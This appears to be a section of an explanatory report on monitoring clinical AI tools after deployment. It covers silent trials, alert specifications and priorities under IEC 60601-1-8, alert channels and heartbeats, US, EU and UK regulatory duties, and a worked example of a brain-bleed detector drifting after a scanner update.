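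These percentages are starting points for busy online services. At a clinic that runs a tool ten times an hour, one failure is 10% of the hour's results. Google suggests adding artificial requests in such cases. A clinic could do this by regularly sending a test scan through the system, although the test scan might succeed while real ones fail.

### Running alerts without showing them to clinicians

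Before clinicians see any alerts, the team can run the software on live data and store its output. Researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one in which a model produced predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months that clinicians did not see.

Silent trials can expose serious problems. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing a swollen kidney in an infant. Its AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was blocked and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

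A silent trial can measure how many degradation alerts a threshold would produce locally, which other hospitals' results may not predict. Welch and colleagues tried their alarm settings at another hospital and found 10.6 alarms per patient per day, close to the 10.3 they had predicted. But the match was partly luck, because blood pressure alarms were four times as frequent as predicted and heart rate alarms less than a third as frequent. In simulated data, Roy and colleagues found that a threshold tuned on one population did not transfer reliably to another, and that false alarms and missed changes depended more on the simulated population than on the disease.

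In the ECG example, a month-long silent trial would cover 15,000 tracings, about 300 of them unusable. Technicians could read every tracing that setting A flags and a random sample of the rest, which would give good estimates of both settings' accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends counting how often a model is used on patients it wasn't designed for.

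Rare faults are harder to test. If a laboratory link fails twice a year, there is about an 85% chance that it won't fail during a one-month trial. The team can instead replay old data with the laboratory results removed and measure how long the warning takes to appear. Someone outside the ward should also watch the stored alerts during the trial, because a real fault could be harming patients while the warnings are hidden from ward staff. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance on how to run silent trials in healthcare.

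A silent trial of any length can't show how people respond to alerts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that hiding the AI's output removed the risk of automation bias but also prevented the study from measuring it. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* therefore recommends a later pilot in which clinicians see the output, to test whether alerts reach the right people, whether recipients understand them and why they override them.

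The ECG hospital could run such a pilot by using A on some days and B on others, and counting the unusable tracings that staff repeat before anyone relies on them. If the true shares repeated are 45% and 63%, as in the example, the hospital would need roughly 120 unusable ECGs under each setting, or 12 days of each. But 24 days is too short to show whether staff respond less after several months. Alternating the settings could also distort the comparison, because staff who learn to distrust alerts under A may still distrust them the next day under B. Assigning each setting to different wards for longer would avoid that, but differences between the wards could then affect the result.

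## What should an alert specification contain?

A threshold determines when the software raises a signal. The hospital should also decide, before the first fault, who receives the signal, how it reaches them and what they should do. An alert specification records these decisions. The specification for the dead laboratory link at the invented hospital might have 13 fields.

| Field | Entry for the laboratory link | What can go wrong without it |
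| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | No results reach the record, although the laboratory is completing tests | The alert also goes out when the laboratory has no samples |
| Data window | The last 15 minutes | One engineer checks the past hour, another the past day, and they disagree |
| Threshold | No results, where about 35 is normal | A quiet spell counts as a failure |
| Persistence | None; one empty window is enough | Someone adds a second check out of habit and doubles the delay |
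| Severity | Medium | Staff treat the fault like a cardiac arrest, or like a full disk |
| Recipient | Engineer on call, and the nurse in charge of each ward | Everyone assumes that someone else is dealing with it |
| Channel | A page, a banner and blank scores | An email sits unread until Monday |
| Wording | A fixed text, with the time of the last result filled in | A tired engineer writes it during the fault |
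| Expected action | The engineer restores the link; nurses use the paper checklist | Nurses distrust the score but have nothing to use instead |
| Time limit | The engineer accepts the job within 10 minutes | Nobody knows when to start worrying about a lack of response |
| Escalation | A second engineer, then the IT manager on duty | The alert gets no further than a phone with a flat battery |
| Clearing rule | A normal flow for 30 minutes, and the backlog has arrived | Scores reappear while half the results are still missing |
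| Log entry | Times of fault, alert, response and repair, and every score affected | Nobody can find the patients with wrong scores |

The expected action is the best field to fill in first, because most of the others depend on it. IEC 60601-1-8, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for alarms on medical equipment, offers a useful test. Its latest amendment (IEC, 2020) defines an alarm as "clinically actionable" if a panel of experts would agree that the recipient has to act to prevent harm within the time that the alarm's priority implies. An alarm about something the recipient already knows, such as a page to the same nurse every 15 minutes about the same dead link, fails this test.

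The team can set the time limit for accepting a job by working backwards from the hospital's target response time. Suppose the hospital wants someone working on the link within 40 minutes of a failure, and the software needs 15 minutes to detect the failure. If two engineers in turn each have 10 minutes to accept the job and neither does, the manager's phone rings 35 minutes after the failure, 5 minutes before the deadline. With a limit of 20 minutes each, it would ring after 55 minutes, which is too late.

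Escalation also requires the system to record whether anyone has accepted responsibility for the alert. In IEC's scheme, a recipient can accept or reject responsibility. If the recipient does neither within a set period, the system marks responsibility as undefined, meaning that nobody is responding. IEC does not allow this label when the devices have lost contact with each other. If an engineer sleeps through a page, the alert should go to a colleague, but if the engineer's phone has no signal, the alert should be sent by a different route. The word "escalation" can cause confusion because IEC uses it for raising an alarm's priority or urgency and calls sending the alarm to someone else "redirection", while many hospital staff would call both escalation.

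The clearing rule sets whether an alert stops when the fault stops or continues until somebody deliberately ends it. The standard calls the second kind "latching". The banner on the ward should clear automatically, or nurses will go on ignoring scores after they become reliable again. The engineer's alert should latch, because if the link fails for 20 minutes every night and then recovers, the open alert may be the only trace left by morning.

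The log is most useful after the repair. Once the missing results arrive, the software can recalculate every score from the hours of the fault and list the patients whose risk has crossed the alarm threshold. At the invented hospital, the feverish woman whose displayed risk was 8% would appear on that list at 31%. A doctor should see her immediately, even if no one yet knows why the link failed.

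### Ranking alarms by the harm they could prevent

IEC (2006) distinguishes physiological alarm conditions, which arise from a measurement of the patient (such as a high heart rate), from technical alarm conditions, which arise from the equipment or the alarm system. Its examples of technical conditions include a disconnected sensor, a noisy signal and an algorithm that cannot classify the available data. A risk score that is missing its blood test results is similar to the last example, so degradation alerts have much in common with technical alarms.

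Both kinds of alarm use the same three priorities. The 2006 text bases them on how badly and how soon the patient could be harmed if nobody responds.

| Possible harm | Too soon for staff to correct the problem, usually | Soon, but usually with time to correct it | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
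| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

Since 2020 the standard has also linked each priority to the recipient's work. A high-priority alarm should interrupt that work, a medium-priority one should make the recipient re-plan it, and a low-priority one should affect only plans for later work. *When is an Alarm not an Alarm* (O'Brien, 2018) gives changing a dressing and inserting a line as examples of such work.

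*Subclause 6.1.2*, a copy of the standard's explanatory notes on priority, gives approximate times for the columns. Harm is immediate if it is likely within seconds to several minutes, prompt if it takes at least several to many minutes, and delayed if it takes many minutes to hours. The notes recommend the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, and reserve high priority for the few problems that need a response within a couple of minutes.

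By these rules, the dead laboratory link is a medium-priority fault. A patient with undetected sepsis could die, but the harm usually develops over hours, so a nurse can finish the dressing before switching to the paper checklist. The size of the technical fault doesn't affect the ranking. A server failure that stops every report in the finance department would get no clinical priority, while one lost blood result could deserve the same priority as the dead link if a patient's treatment depended on it.

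Manufacturers and hospitals have their own versions of this ranking. According to its manual, Zoll's X Series monitor always gives patient alarms high priority and urgent technical alerts medium priority, and users cannot switch the technical alerts off. UTMB's *Patient Care Alarm Systems*, a policy from a Texas hospital system, has three levels and calls the lowest an "advisory alarm". The IEC does not class an advisory as an alarm, because nobody should rely on it to control a risk. One of the IEC's examples is a notice that a battery will need replacing in a day. A specification that uses the word "advisory" should therefore define it.

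### Does the alarm standard cover a risk score?

The current edition is 2.2, which combines the 2006 text with amendments from 2012 and 2020. IEC has had the standard under periodic review since October 2025. A separate third edition now looks unlikely. *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards* (In Compliance Magazine) reports that the committee plans to merge the alarm rules into the fourth edition of IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, with the first nearly complete draft expected in late 2028.

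Edition 2.2 covers medical electrical equipment and medical electrical systems (IEC, 2020). A score built into a bedside monitor is covered, but one that runs on the hospital's record servers probably is not. The draft definitions for the fourth edition support this reading, because they limit "medical electrical equipment" to electrical devices that have a part applied to the patient, transfer energy or substances to or from the patient, or detect such a transfer.

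This could still change. The responsible committee's title now includes software, according to its business plan (IEC, 2026). One of the 12 groups writing the fourth edition is responsible for software, including stand-alone medical software, and plans to add guidance on AI.

The *Guideline for Patient Monitoring and Medical Alarm Systems in hospitals* (2025), from the Dutch Society for Medical Physics (NVKF), distinguishes medical alarm systems by their purpose. An early warning score that staff can see in the patient's record is not an alarm, and the record's servers are not part of the alarm system. But if the supplier intends a module of the record to raise alarms that need an immediate response, the module may count as a medical alarm system. A hospital could start using a score as an alarm without buying anything, for example by relying on its pop-up message to summon nurses.

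Designers of most risk scores can therefore borrow from the standard but do not have to follow it. The standard also leaves much of the specification open, because it does not prescribe which conditions should trigger an alarm or what priority each alarm should have.

### Eight channels and how they fail

| Channel | What it interrupts | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label beside the result | Nothing | The reader takes in the number and skips the label, or copies the number into a note without it |
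| Blank result with a reason | The use of that one result | Staff who rarely look at the score don't notice that it has gone |
| Banner across the screen | Very little | Staff stop seeing it after a few days, and those away from a screen never see it |
| Blocking window | Whatever the user is doing in the record | Users click it away unread, or it delays an urgent order |
| Page | Any work, including care of another patient | The battery is flat, or the rota lists last week's engineer |
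| Email | Nothing until the reader opens it | It arrives overnight or among 80 others |
| Dashboard | Nothing | Nobody is looking at it |
| Ticket | The hospital team's plans for the day or week | It waits in a queue, or someone closes it without a repair |

IEC distinguishes between distributed alarm systems and distributed information systems. In an alarm system, each device either confirms that the alarm has reached the next device or raises a technical alarm. An information system does not guarantee delivery, so IEC does not accept it as a way to control a risk. Dashboards and ordinary emails are information systems. They are suitable for reporting slow changes in the data, as with the weekly run counts that Mayo Clinic's imaging team receives, but not as the only warning of a failed connection.

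An alarm can reach staff without all of its information. NVKF describes call systems that connect to a device through a simple "nurse call" socket. When the device raises an alarm, the system lights a lamp or sends a message to a phone, but it doesn't pass on the cause or the patient's condition. NVKF also lists faulty components and mishandled distribution systems among the ways alarms get lost. IEC (2014) has a separate technical report on sending alarms over hospital networks, with examples that include nurse-call systems and handsets.

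The evidence on how people use these channels is mostly indirect. Experiments on withholding AI recommendations suggest that a blank result is safer than a label when the data are seriously wrong. The silent messages from the San Francisco monitors show how quickly messages can accumulate in a channel that interrupts nobody. The monitors' shared foghorn tone shows why serious and minor faults need different signals.

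A hospital can combine channels so that each compensates for another's weakness. For the laboratory link, one page at 02:30 interrupts each nurse in charge. The blank scores then remain on the screen for anyone who missed the page or came on duty later. This would have helped the feverish woman, who arrived 90 minutes after the page, because her nurse would have seen an explanation instead of a score of 8%.

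### A worked specification for five faults

The invented hospital also runs a deterioration score, which estimates every inpatient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. It uses vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen level and temperature) and blood tests. The table shows part of its specification.

| Fault | Recipient | Channel | Message | Effect on the score |
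| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One missing laboratory value | The patient's nurse | Label beside the score | "Creatinine overdue since 03:10. Risk is 6% to 9%, depending on the result." | A range if all of it calls for the same care; otherwise blank |
| Vital signs too old | The patient's nurse | Blank result with a reason | "No score. Last blood pressure 21:40. Measure vital signs to get a new score." | Withheld until someone enters new readings |
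| Whole laboratory feed down | Engineer on call; nurse in charge of each ward | Page to both; banner and blank results for all staff | "No blood results since 02:10. Scores are off on all wards. Use the paper checklist." | Withheld for every patient |
| Shifted average of one input | Hospital team | Ticket | "Average sodium up from 138 to 141 since 3 March. Ask the laboratory about new equipment or reagents by 5 March." | None during the investigation |
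| Confirmed fall in performance | Hospital team and manufacturer; then all clinicians who use the score | Phone call to the team and manufacturer; banner and email for clinicians | "Score switched off at 14:00. It was missing 40 in 100 patients who deteriorated, up from 20. Use the paper checklist." | Off until a corrected version passes a new validation |

The shifted sodium average goes to the hospital team first because clinicians can do nothing useful with it. A nurse can't tell whether the laboratory has changed a reagent or the hospital has admitted different patients, and either change may leave the score as accurate as before. Suppose the team gets 12 such signals a year and one of them reflects a harmful change. Sending them all to the hospital's 400 clinicians would produce 4,800 messages, 4,400 of them about harmless changes. Some clinicians would also disregard good scores each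 time.

The hospital team can usually settle this in a day by phoning the laboratory and then recalculating yesterday's scores with three units subtracted from every sodium result. Clalit's team similarly recalculated its predictions after the testing kit changed. If two of 600 patients cross the alarm threshold, a doctor can review those two while an engineer corrects the input. If 60 cross it, every ward needs a warning the same afternoon.

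Clinicians go on using a score that may be wrong while the team investigates, so the ticket needs a deadline. The specification should also state what happens if the team misses it. Two days is too long for an input that can greatly change a patient's estimated risk, as lactate can in the sepsis score. The team might have four hours, after which the software withholds the scores that depend on the doubtful test.

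The confirmed fall in performance is different because the team has already compared the score with what happened to patients. Clinicians then need to know about it, including those who looked after patients while the score was failing. The hospital could switch the score off everywhere, or only in one ward if all the misses came from there.

The specification also has to define which alerts suppress others. If the whole laboratory feed stops, the software will soon find an overdue blood test for almost every patient. *A.1 General guidance*, a copy of the alarm standard's general notes, warns that one problem can set off many redundant alarms. The standard permits software to suppress an alarm when a related one of higher priority has recently gone off. For the deterioration score, the feed alert should suppress the labels about single blood tests but not the messages about old vital signs,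 because a nurse can still take a blood pressure. When the feed recovers, the software has to check each patient again, or a sample that went missing during the night would go unnoticed.

### One fault, two messages

A typical poor message about the laboratory feed might look like this:

> Warning 4012: data quality issue detected. Model output may be unreliable.

The nurse can't tell which model the alert refers to, whether it affects her patients, or what to do about it. Because the alert says "may", it would be true of any prediction. She will probably close the window and carry on.

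A better message about the same fault:

> Deterioration scores are off on all wards. No blood results have arrived since 02:10. Use the paper checklist, and phone the laboratory on 5550 for urgent results. The next update is at 03:00.

The alert message states what is wrong, which results are affected, since when, and what to do. The most useful fact comes first, because a pager or a phone's lock screen may show only the first line. The message describes which data have stopped arriving and leaves out any guess at the cause. If it read "laboratory system failure", some nurses might stop sending samples even if the laboratory was analysing them normally.

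The alert should also give the time of the last result. The software detected the fault at 02:25, but the last result arrived at 02:10. If the message gave only 02:25, the scores between those times would look reliable. A doctor who noted a risk of 5% at 02:15 needs to know that this score came after the results had stopped.

The engineer needs a different message about the same fault, such as "Laboratory link: no results since 02:10, normally 140 an hour. Analysers running. Accept by 02:40." She can judge the scale of the problem from the normal rate, and she doesn't have to call the laboratory to ask whether the analysers are running.

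A number that helps software can be useless to a person reading an alert. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) proposes that software keep doubtful diagnosis codes and attach to each an estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that the code reflects the patient's true condition. Another program could use that probability to give the code less weight, but a nurse who reads "data fidelity 0.62" still doesn't know whether to trust the AI's score. Stummer acknowledges that such values can suggest more precision than they have. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using everyday scenarios to explain a model's uncertainty to people without technical training. Neither proposal has been tested in practice.

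IEC requires manufacturers to validate alarms that use a synthetic voice, for example through usability tests in a simulated clinical setting, and written messages should be tested too. The hospital can do this with little effort by showing the message to ten nurses who have not seen it before and asking each what she would do next. If one nurse in five would misunderstand it, a test with ten has an 89% chance of revealing at least one misunderstanding, compared with 67% for a test with five. The hospital should run the test on the real screen during a busy simulated shift, because nurses who would understand a message when reading it is their only task may misunderstand it when they are busy.

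### When the monitoring itself stops

If the monitoring program crashes, it sends no alerts, which can look the same as having no faults to report. The usual safeguard is for the monitor to send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a second program that alerts an engineer when the signal stops. The second program should run on a different server and send its alerts by a different route, because a power cut that stops both programs would otherwise go unreported.

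Heartbeats sometimes get lost even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the monitor sends one every five minutes, or 288 a day, and 1% go missing at random. An alert for every missing heartbeat would produce about three false warnings a day. Waiting for two in a row would reduce that to about one a month, and waiting for three, to one every nine or ten years. Waiting for three would still alert the engineer to a real crash within 15 minutes.

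A heartbeat can also continue when the monitoring has become useless, for example if the program keeps checking yesterday's file. Each heartbeat should therefore include the time of the newest data and the number of checks completed, and the second program should raise an alert if either stops advancing.

Only a test can show that an alert works all the way from the fault to the person who has to act. IEC requires the instructions for medical equipment to explain how and when to verify the alarm system. For the deterioration score, an engineer could create a fictional patient each week, order a creatinine test for her and never send a result. The label should appear when the test becomes overdue. Once a month, the engineer could cut the laboratory feed to a test copy of the score, let the real page go out marked as a test, and measure how long the colleague on call takes to accept it.

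Adam Wright unintentionally ran a test of this kind when he demonstrated the thyroid reminder in Boston, more than three years after the drug's code changed. A routine test might have found the fault much sooner, but only if someone had entered the test patient's prescription again each time. With a fictional patient saved in 2008, the prescription would have kept the old code and the reminder would have continued to pass the test.

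Test faults carry risks. A fictional patient can end up on a real ward list or in the hospital's statistics, so every program that counts patients has to exclude that patient. Staff who receive too many test pages may treat a real one as another test. People probably also respond faster to an announced test, because they expect the page, than they would to a real page at 02:30 on a Sunday.

Even after 12 successful monthly tests, the alert route could plausibly be failing up to 22% of the time. After 52 successful weekly tests, that upper limit falls to about 6%. Both figures assume that nothing has changed between tests, so the team should repeat the test after every software update. NVKF's *Appendix Tool 1 and 2* (2025) recommends trying updates in a separate test environment before clinical use. This can catch a broken rule but not an out-of-date phone number in the live system.

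## Who is responsible for watching, telling and acting?

An alert specification binds only the hospital that writes it. The invented hospital can tell its engineer to accept a job within 10 minutes, but it cannot make the manufacturer of the sepsis score monitor the product or warn other customers about a fault. Those duties have to come from the law or a contract. American and European law requires manufacturers to watch for harm from their devices, but it is less specific about gradual loss of accuracy and about what hospitals must do.

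### What FDA asks of manufacturers

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 gives detailed advice on AI devices, but it is marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain recommendations rather than rules. A manufacturer preparing an application should check whether FDA has issued the final version. With or without the guidance, manufacturers must report incidents and run a quality system, which is a set of written procedures for designing products, checking them and correcting faults. FDA expects that system to cover the risk that an AI device's performance will get worse.

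In the draft, FDA recommends a monitoring plan that explains how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance and look for likely causes, such as corrupted data, a different mix of patients or new habits among users. The plan should explain how the manufacturer will correct problems promptly and tell users what the monitoring has found. With such a plan, the maker of the sepsis score would have a procedure for telling other hospitals if it discovered at one hospital that the score's gap-filling rule could hide a broken link.

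Whether FDA can insist on such a plan depends on how the device reaches the market.

| Route | Type of device | Can FDA require a monitoring plan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | Substantially equivalent to a device already on sale | Generally not, unless a plan is a "special control", a rule for every device of that type |
| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | Yes, by making a plan a special control for the new type |
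| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Yes, as a condition of approval |

Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included a plan for surveillance after deployment. Manufacturers of the other 91% may still monitor their products, but hospitals have no published plan to hold them to.

A manufacturer can also leave some of the monitoring to its customers. If a device is safe only when users keep checking its performance, FDA wants the labelling to describe the tools for this and how to use them. A hospital that buys such a device takes on the checking, so it should find out how much work that involves before signing the contract.

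FDA asks manufacturers to explain lost inputs only if the loss may stop the device from producing a result. This request would not cover the invented sepsis score, which fills in missing values and always produces a result. FDA separately asks for all known limitations, and a careful manufacturer would include the rule for filling in missing values among them.

FDA also wants manufacturers to explain any setting that users can change, including alert thresholds. In the application, manufacturers should specify who may change the setting, what training that person needs, and whether the change applies to one patient, one hospital or a whole network. In the labelling, they should explain how users can tell which setting is active. Suppose an administrator raised the invented ward's alarm threshold from 20% to 35% to reduce alarms. The feverish woman's alarm would then stay silent even if her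 lactate result arrived and her score was correctly displayed as 31%. A nurse who didn't know about the new threshold might be reassured by the silence.

On 30 September 2025, FDA asked the public how people measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It wanted methods, including ways to detect drift, that were already in use at scale in clinical settings and supported by real-world evidence (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). FDA also asked what triggers a closer investigation and how organisations respond when performance falls. Comments were due by 1 December.

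Newberger questions whether FDA could add monitoring duties to devices it has already authorised without them. She argues that FDA would need a change in the statute to impose different requirements on AI devices alone. Her law firm offers to help manufacturers write their comments, so she has an interest in the outcome. But if she is right, FDA could be unable to require good monitoring for many tools that hospitals already use, even if it learns a great deal about how to do it.

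### A 2026 rule that requires labels but no monitoring

In June 2026, the FDA published binding rules for AI software that takes measurements from medical images. The Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) traces the rules to a De Novo application from Caption Health. The company's software estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat.

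The special controls require labelling that describes the inputs, the compatible imaging equipment and the patients for whom the manufacturer validated the software. The labelling must also describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality. A manufacturer could meet this requirement with a paragraph in a manual, even if the person taking the images never reads it. None of the controls requires the software to check an image before giving a result, or the manufacturer to monitor accuracy after the sale.

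Some software has a predetermined change control plan, which lets the manufacturer make certain changes that FDA has agreed to in advance. The labelling for this software must include a version history and explain how users will learn of each change. A hospital should therefore hear about a planned update, but nothing in these special controls ensures that it hears about an unplanned decline in accuracy.

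The omission will probably affect later products too. Other manufacturers can now bring similar software to market through a 510(k), and FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan on that route unless the plan is a special control. The order codifies a decision FDA made in February 2023, so it does not show how the agency has responded to the comments it collected in 2025.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

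The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a device's safety, usability and adverse events after they start selling it. At a conference session covered in DI Europe's *AI after deployment*, Hugh Harvey, who runs the firm Hardian Health, stressed that this duty is continuous and that approval is only permission to sell.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks. This suits gradual degradation better than a duty to report single accidents. But somebody still has to notice the incidents, and users often don't notice when a score is slightly wrong.

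The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals, which it calls deployers. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. The manufacturer must supply instructions that cover accuracy and input data, design the system so people can oversee and stop it, and monitor it after the sale.

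The AI Act also makes a hospital responsible for the suitability of any input data it controls. At the invented hospital, that would include results sent over its own laboratory link. But the rule that filled in 1.2 for the missing lactate belongs to the manufacturer, so each side could reasonably blame the other for the 8%.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a blog post from deepc, which sells an AI platform to radiology departments, tells institutions that under the AI Act, demonstrating safe performance is "no longer optional". But an amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

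In Great Britain, manufacturers have had stricter legal duties to monitor devices after sale since June 2025. The regulator, the MHRA, also plans clearer standards for AI devices. The most practical document for hospitals is the Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance, which is advice rather than law. The College wrote it for NHS radiology and oncology departments after a public consultation. It covers AI that works on images but not other productivity tools, such as AI that drafts letters.

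| Rules or advice | Status | Who has to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US rules on quality systems and incident reports | In force | Manufacturers, and hospitals for some incidents |
| FDA's guidance of January 2025 | Recommendations, issued as a draft | Manufacturers |
| FDA's order of June 2026 | In force for one type of imaging software | Manufacturers |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Mainly manufacturers |
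| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for medical devices | Passed, but not applicable until August 2028 | Manufacturers and hospitals |
| Royal College of Radiologists' guidance | Advice | NHS radiology and oncology departments |

### What three organisations check

Mayo Clinic's radiology AI team began writing a separate monitoring plan for each of its algorithms in spring 2024. Cook and colleagues describe checks at three intervals.

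| How often | What the team checks | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily | Technical failures, high memory use and errors that users report | IT staff, by automatic email or ticket |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, changes in the data and users' responses | The monitoring team; dashboards also go to managers and to the person who first proposed the algorithm |
| Yearly | A year of data, feedback from users and parts of the monitoring plan itself | The steering committee, which requires the review |

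The software sorts error tickets by severity, and the person who reported an error hears when the team has fixed it. The team bases its control limits for run counts on earlier years. It bases the limits for scanner settings and patients' characteristics on the data it used to develop the algorithm, and widens them once the algorithm has performed adequately on new settings or kinds of patients.

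The responses to these problems varied. While scans were not reaching the nerve-fibre tool automatically, support staff ran it by hand for anyone who asked. The team retired the prostate tool after finding that a substitute was already in use. A new user's mistaken clicks on body-composition results led to better training materials.

The team stopped sending images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than half a millimetre to the tool that failed on photon-counting CT scans. The tool had often run for more than an hour on these images before failing, longer than a specialist needed to draw the outlines unaided. Excluding them therefore saved time even before a better model was ready.

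Every problem Cook and colleagues describe either stopped results from appearing or confused a user. None involved a tool that kept running while its answers got worse, which is the hardest kind of fault to detect. For three algorithms, the team can look for this kind of fault by comparing the original outlines with the versions specialists corrected, which it keeps. The paper does not report how many alerts were false or how long faults lasted before anyone noticed.

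Mayo also built these algorithms itself, so the people who find a fault can change the model. A hospital that buys a tool can stop sending scans to it, as Mayo did, but usually has to ask the manufacturer for a better version.

Stanford's programme has a wider scope. Keyes and colleagues divide monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact, which means whether a tool still benefits clinicians and patients. The invented sepsis score could pass the first two checks and fail the third, for instance if doctors had started to order antibiotics so early that they no longer learned anything new from the alarm.

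Geraldine Dean is the clinical lead for AI at Unilabs/TMC, which has fifteen AI tools in use. She spoke about monitoring them at a webinar in March 2026, and deepc's account of the webinar lists three things to monitor: the technical system, the stability of the algorithm and the way clinicians use its results. Monitoring how clinicians use the results can reveal automation bias, which Stanford's three categories do not single out. If a tool is right 90% of the time and radiologists accept every result, including the wrong ones, its run counts and accuracy will still look normal.

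Many hospitals do much less. Ten of the people interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring the AI they worked with, and others often relied on reviewing old cases by hand. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reviewed prediction models used in hospitals and found few papers that described any ongoing monitoring.

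### One alert, from the first signal to the restart

A hypothetical hospital has bought an AI tool that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologists' reading list. The hospital has two scanners, and each takes 200 head scans a week. One scan in ten shows a bleed. The tool finds 90% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 3% of the scans without a bleed.

On Monday 2 March, an engineer from the scanner company updates the software on the second scanner. The update makes the images smoother, and nobody tells the people who look after the AI. Two weeks later, a control chart raises a signal because the tool has flagged only 27 of the second scanner's last 400 scans, below the lower control limit of 27.5. The usual number is 47.

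The first job is **triage**, which means finding out whether the signal matters. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that senior clinicians and safety teams do this together, considering how many patients the problem affects, how long it has lasted and how much clinical harm it could do. It also lists explanations other than drift, such as a confusing display, overwork or poor training.

The hospital's AI lead compares the two scanners. The tool has flagged 46 of 400 scans from the first scanner, which is normal, so a change in the hospital's patients is unlikely to be the cause. She then checks the reports of the radiologists, who read every scan whether or not the tool flags it. They found 40 bleeds on the second scanner's images. The tool missed 24 of them, when it should have missed about four. The comparison takes her an hour because the reports already exist.

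**Fallback.** The AI lead switches the tool off for the second scanner and leaves it on for the first. She needs the authority to do this on her own at any hour. Radiologists go back to reading the second scanner's images in order of arrival, with urgent requests first. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, recommends a named steward for each model and a safety board that includes IT and quality staff. The board can sensibly decide whether to retire a tool, but if it meets only once a month, it can't switch one off quickly enough when a problem appears.

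**Notice to clinicians.** Radiologists need to know that the order of their list no longer reflects the AI's output for scans from the second scanner. Doctors in the emergency department need to be told to telephone if they suspect a bleed, because they may have learned to treat hearing nothing in the hour after a scan as a good sign.

The hospital also tells both manufacturers, because fixing the problem locally protects only its own patients. The most useful report includes the scanner model, the old and new software versions, the date of the update and the counts of bleeds found and missed. The AI manufacturer can then identify other customers with the same scanner and warn them before their own charts show a problem.

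Lowering the tool's threshold until it again flags 47 scans a fortnight would return the chart to normal, but the 20 extra flags might include only a few of the missed bleeds. The hospital also may not be entitled to change the threshold. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) supports adjusting tools to local patients, but recommends local recalibration only when the tool and the law allow it.

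The scanner company can restore the old image setting the same afternoon, so the hospital chooses that. If radiologists prefer the smoother images, the AI manufacturer will have to adapt the model, which takes longer. Depending on the change, the manufacturer may need to submit a new application to FDA or may be able to use a predetermined change control plan. The scanner could also produce two versions of each scan, a smooth one for the radiologists and one with the old setting for the AI.

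The review of past results has to start from the update on 2 March, two weeks before the signal. Radiologists have already read all 400 scans, so no diagnosis depends on the review, but the scans with the 24 bleeds that the tool missed may have waited in the list. The team checks how long each one waited and whether the delay affected treatment. If a delay contributed to a death or serious injury, reporting duties may apply.

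This step requires records of the tool's output for each scan and the software version that was running. The team should keep these records for much longer than 30 days, the retention period that caused Luis and colleagues to lose part of their results.

Restoring the old setting may not have solved the problem, so the team tests the tool before restarting it. They run it on the second scanner's new images, without showing radiologists the results, until 50 bleeds have accumulated, which takes about two and a half weeks. They have decided beforehand to restart the tool if it misses no more than eight. If the tool again finds 90% of bleeds, it has a 94% chance of passing. If it has recovered only to 78%, it still has about a 20% chance of passing, so the team monitors the second scanner more closely for some weeks after the restart.

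The alert should stay open until the team has also dealt with the reason for the surprise. Here, the scanner company updated its software without telling the AI team. Cook and colleagues drew a similar lesson at Mayo and now stress involving scanner technologists and medical physicists, who may change the labels that the routing depends on. The invented hospital could change its maintenance contract to require a week's notice of any update, and could run the AI on test images before and after each one.

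### Dividing the work with the manufacturer

Neither the manufacturer nor the hospital in this example could have handled the fault well alone. The manufacturer didn't have the radiologists' reports, so it could not have counted the missed bleeds. The hospital could not tell whether the same update had caused trouble elsewhere.

*AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) recommends one shared dashboard for the manufacturer's legally required surveillance and the hospital's own oversight. Each month the hospital would export a one-page report for each tool, showing its performance, any new risks and the action taken. Sharing one set of figures avoids duplicated work and arguments about whose figures are right. But a monthly report is too slow to warn of a broken data feed. And if the manufacturer runs the dashboard, the hospital depends on the seller for evidence about the product.

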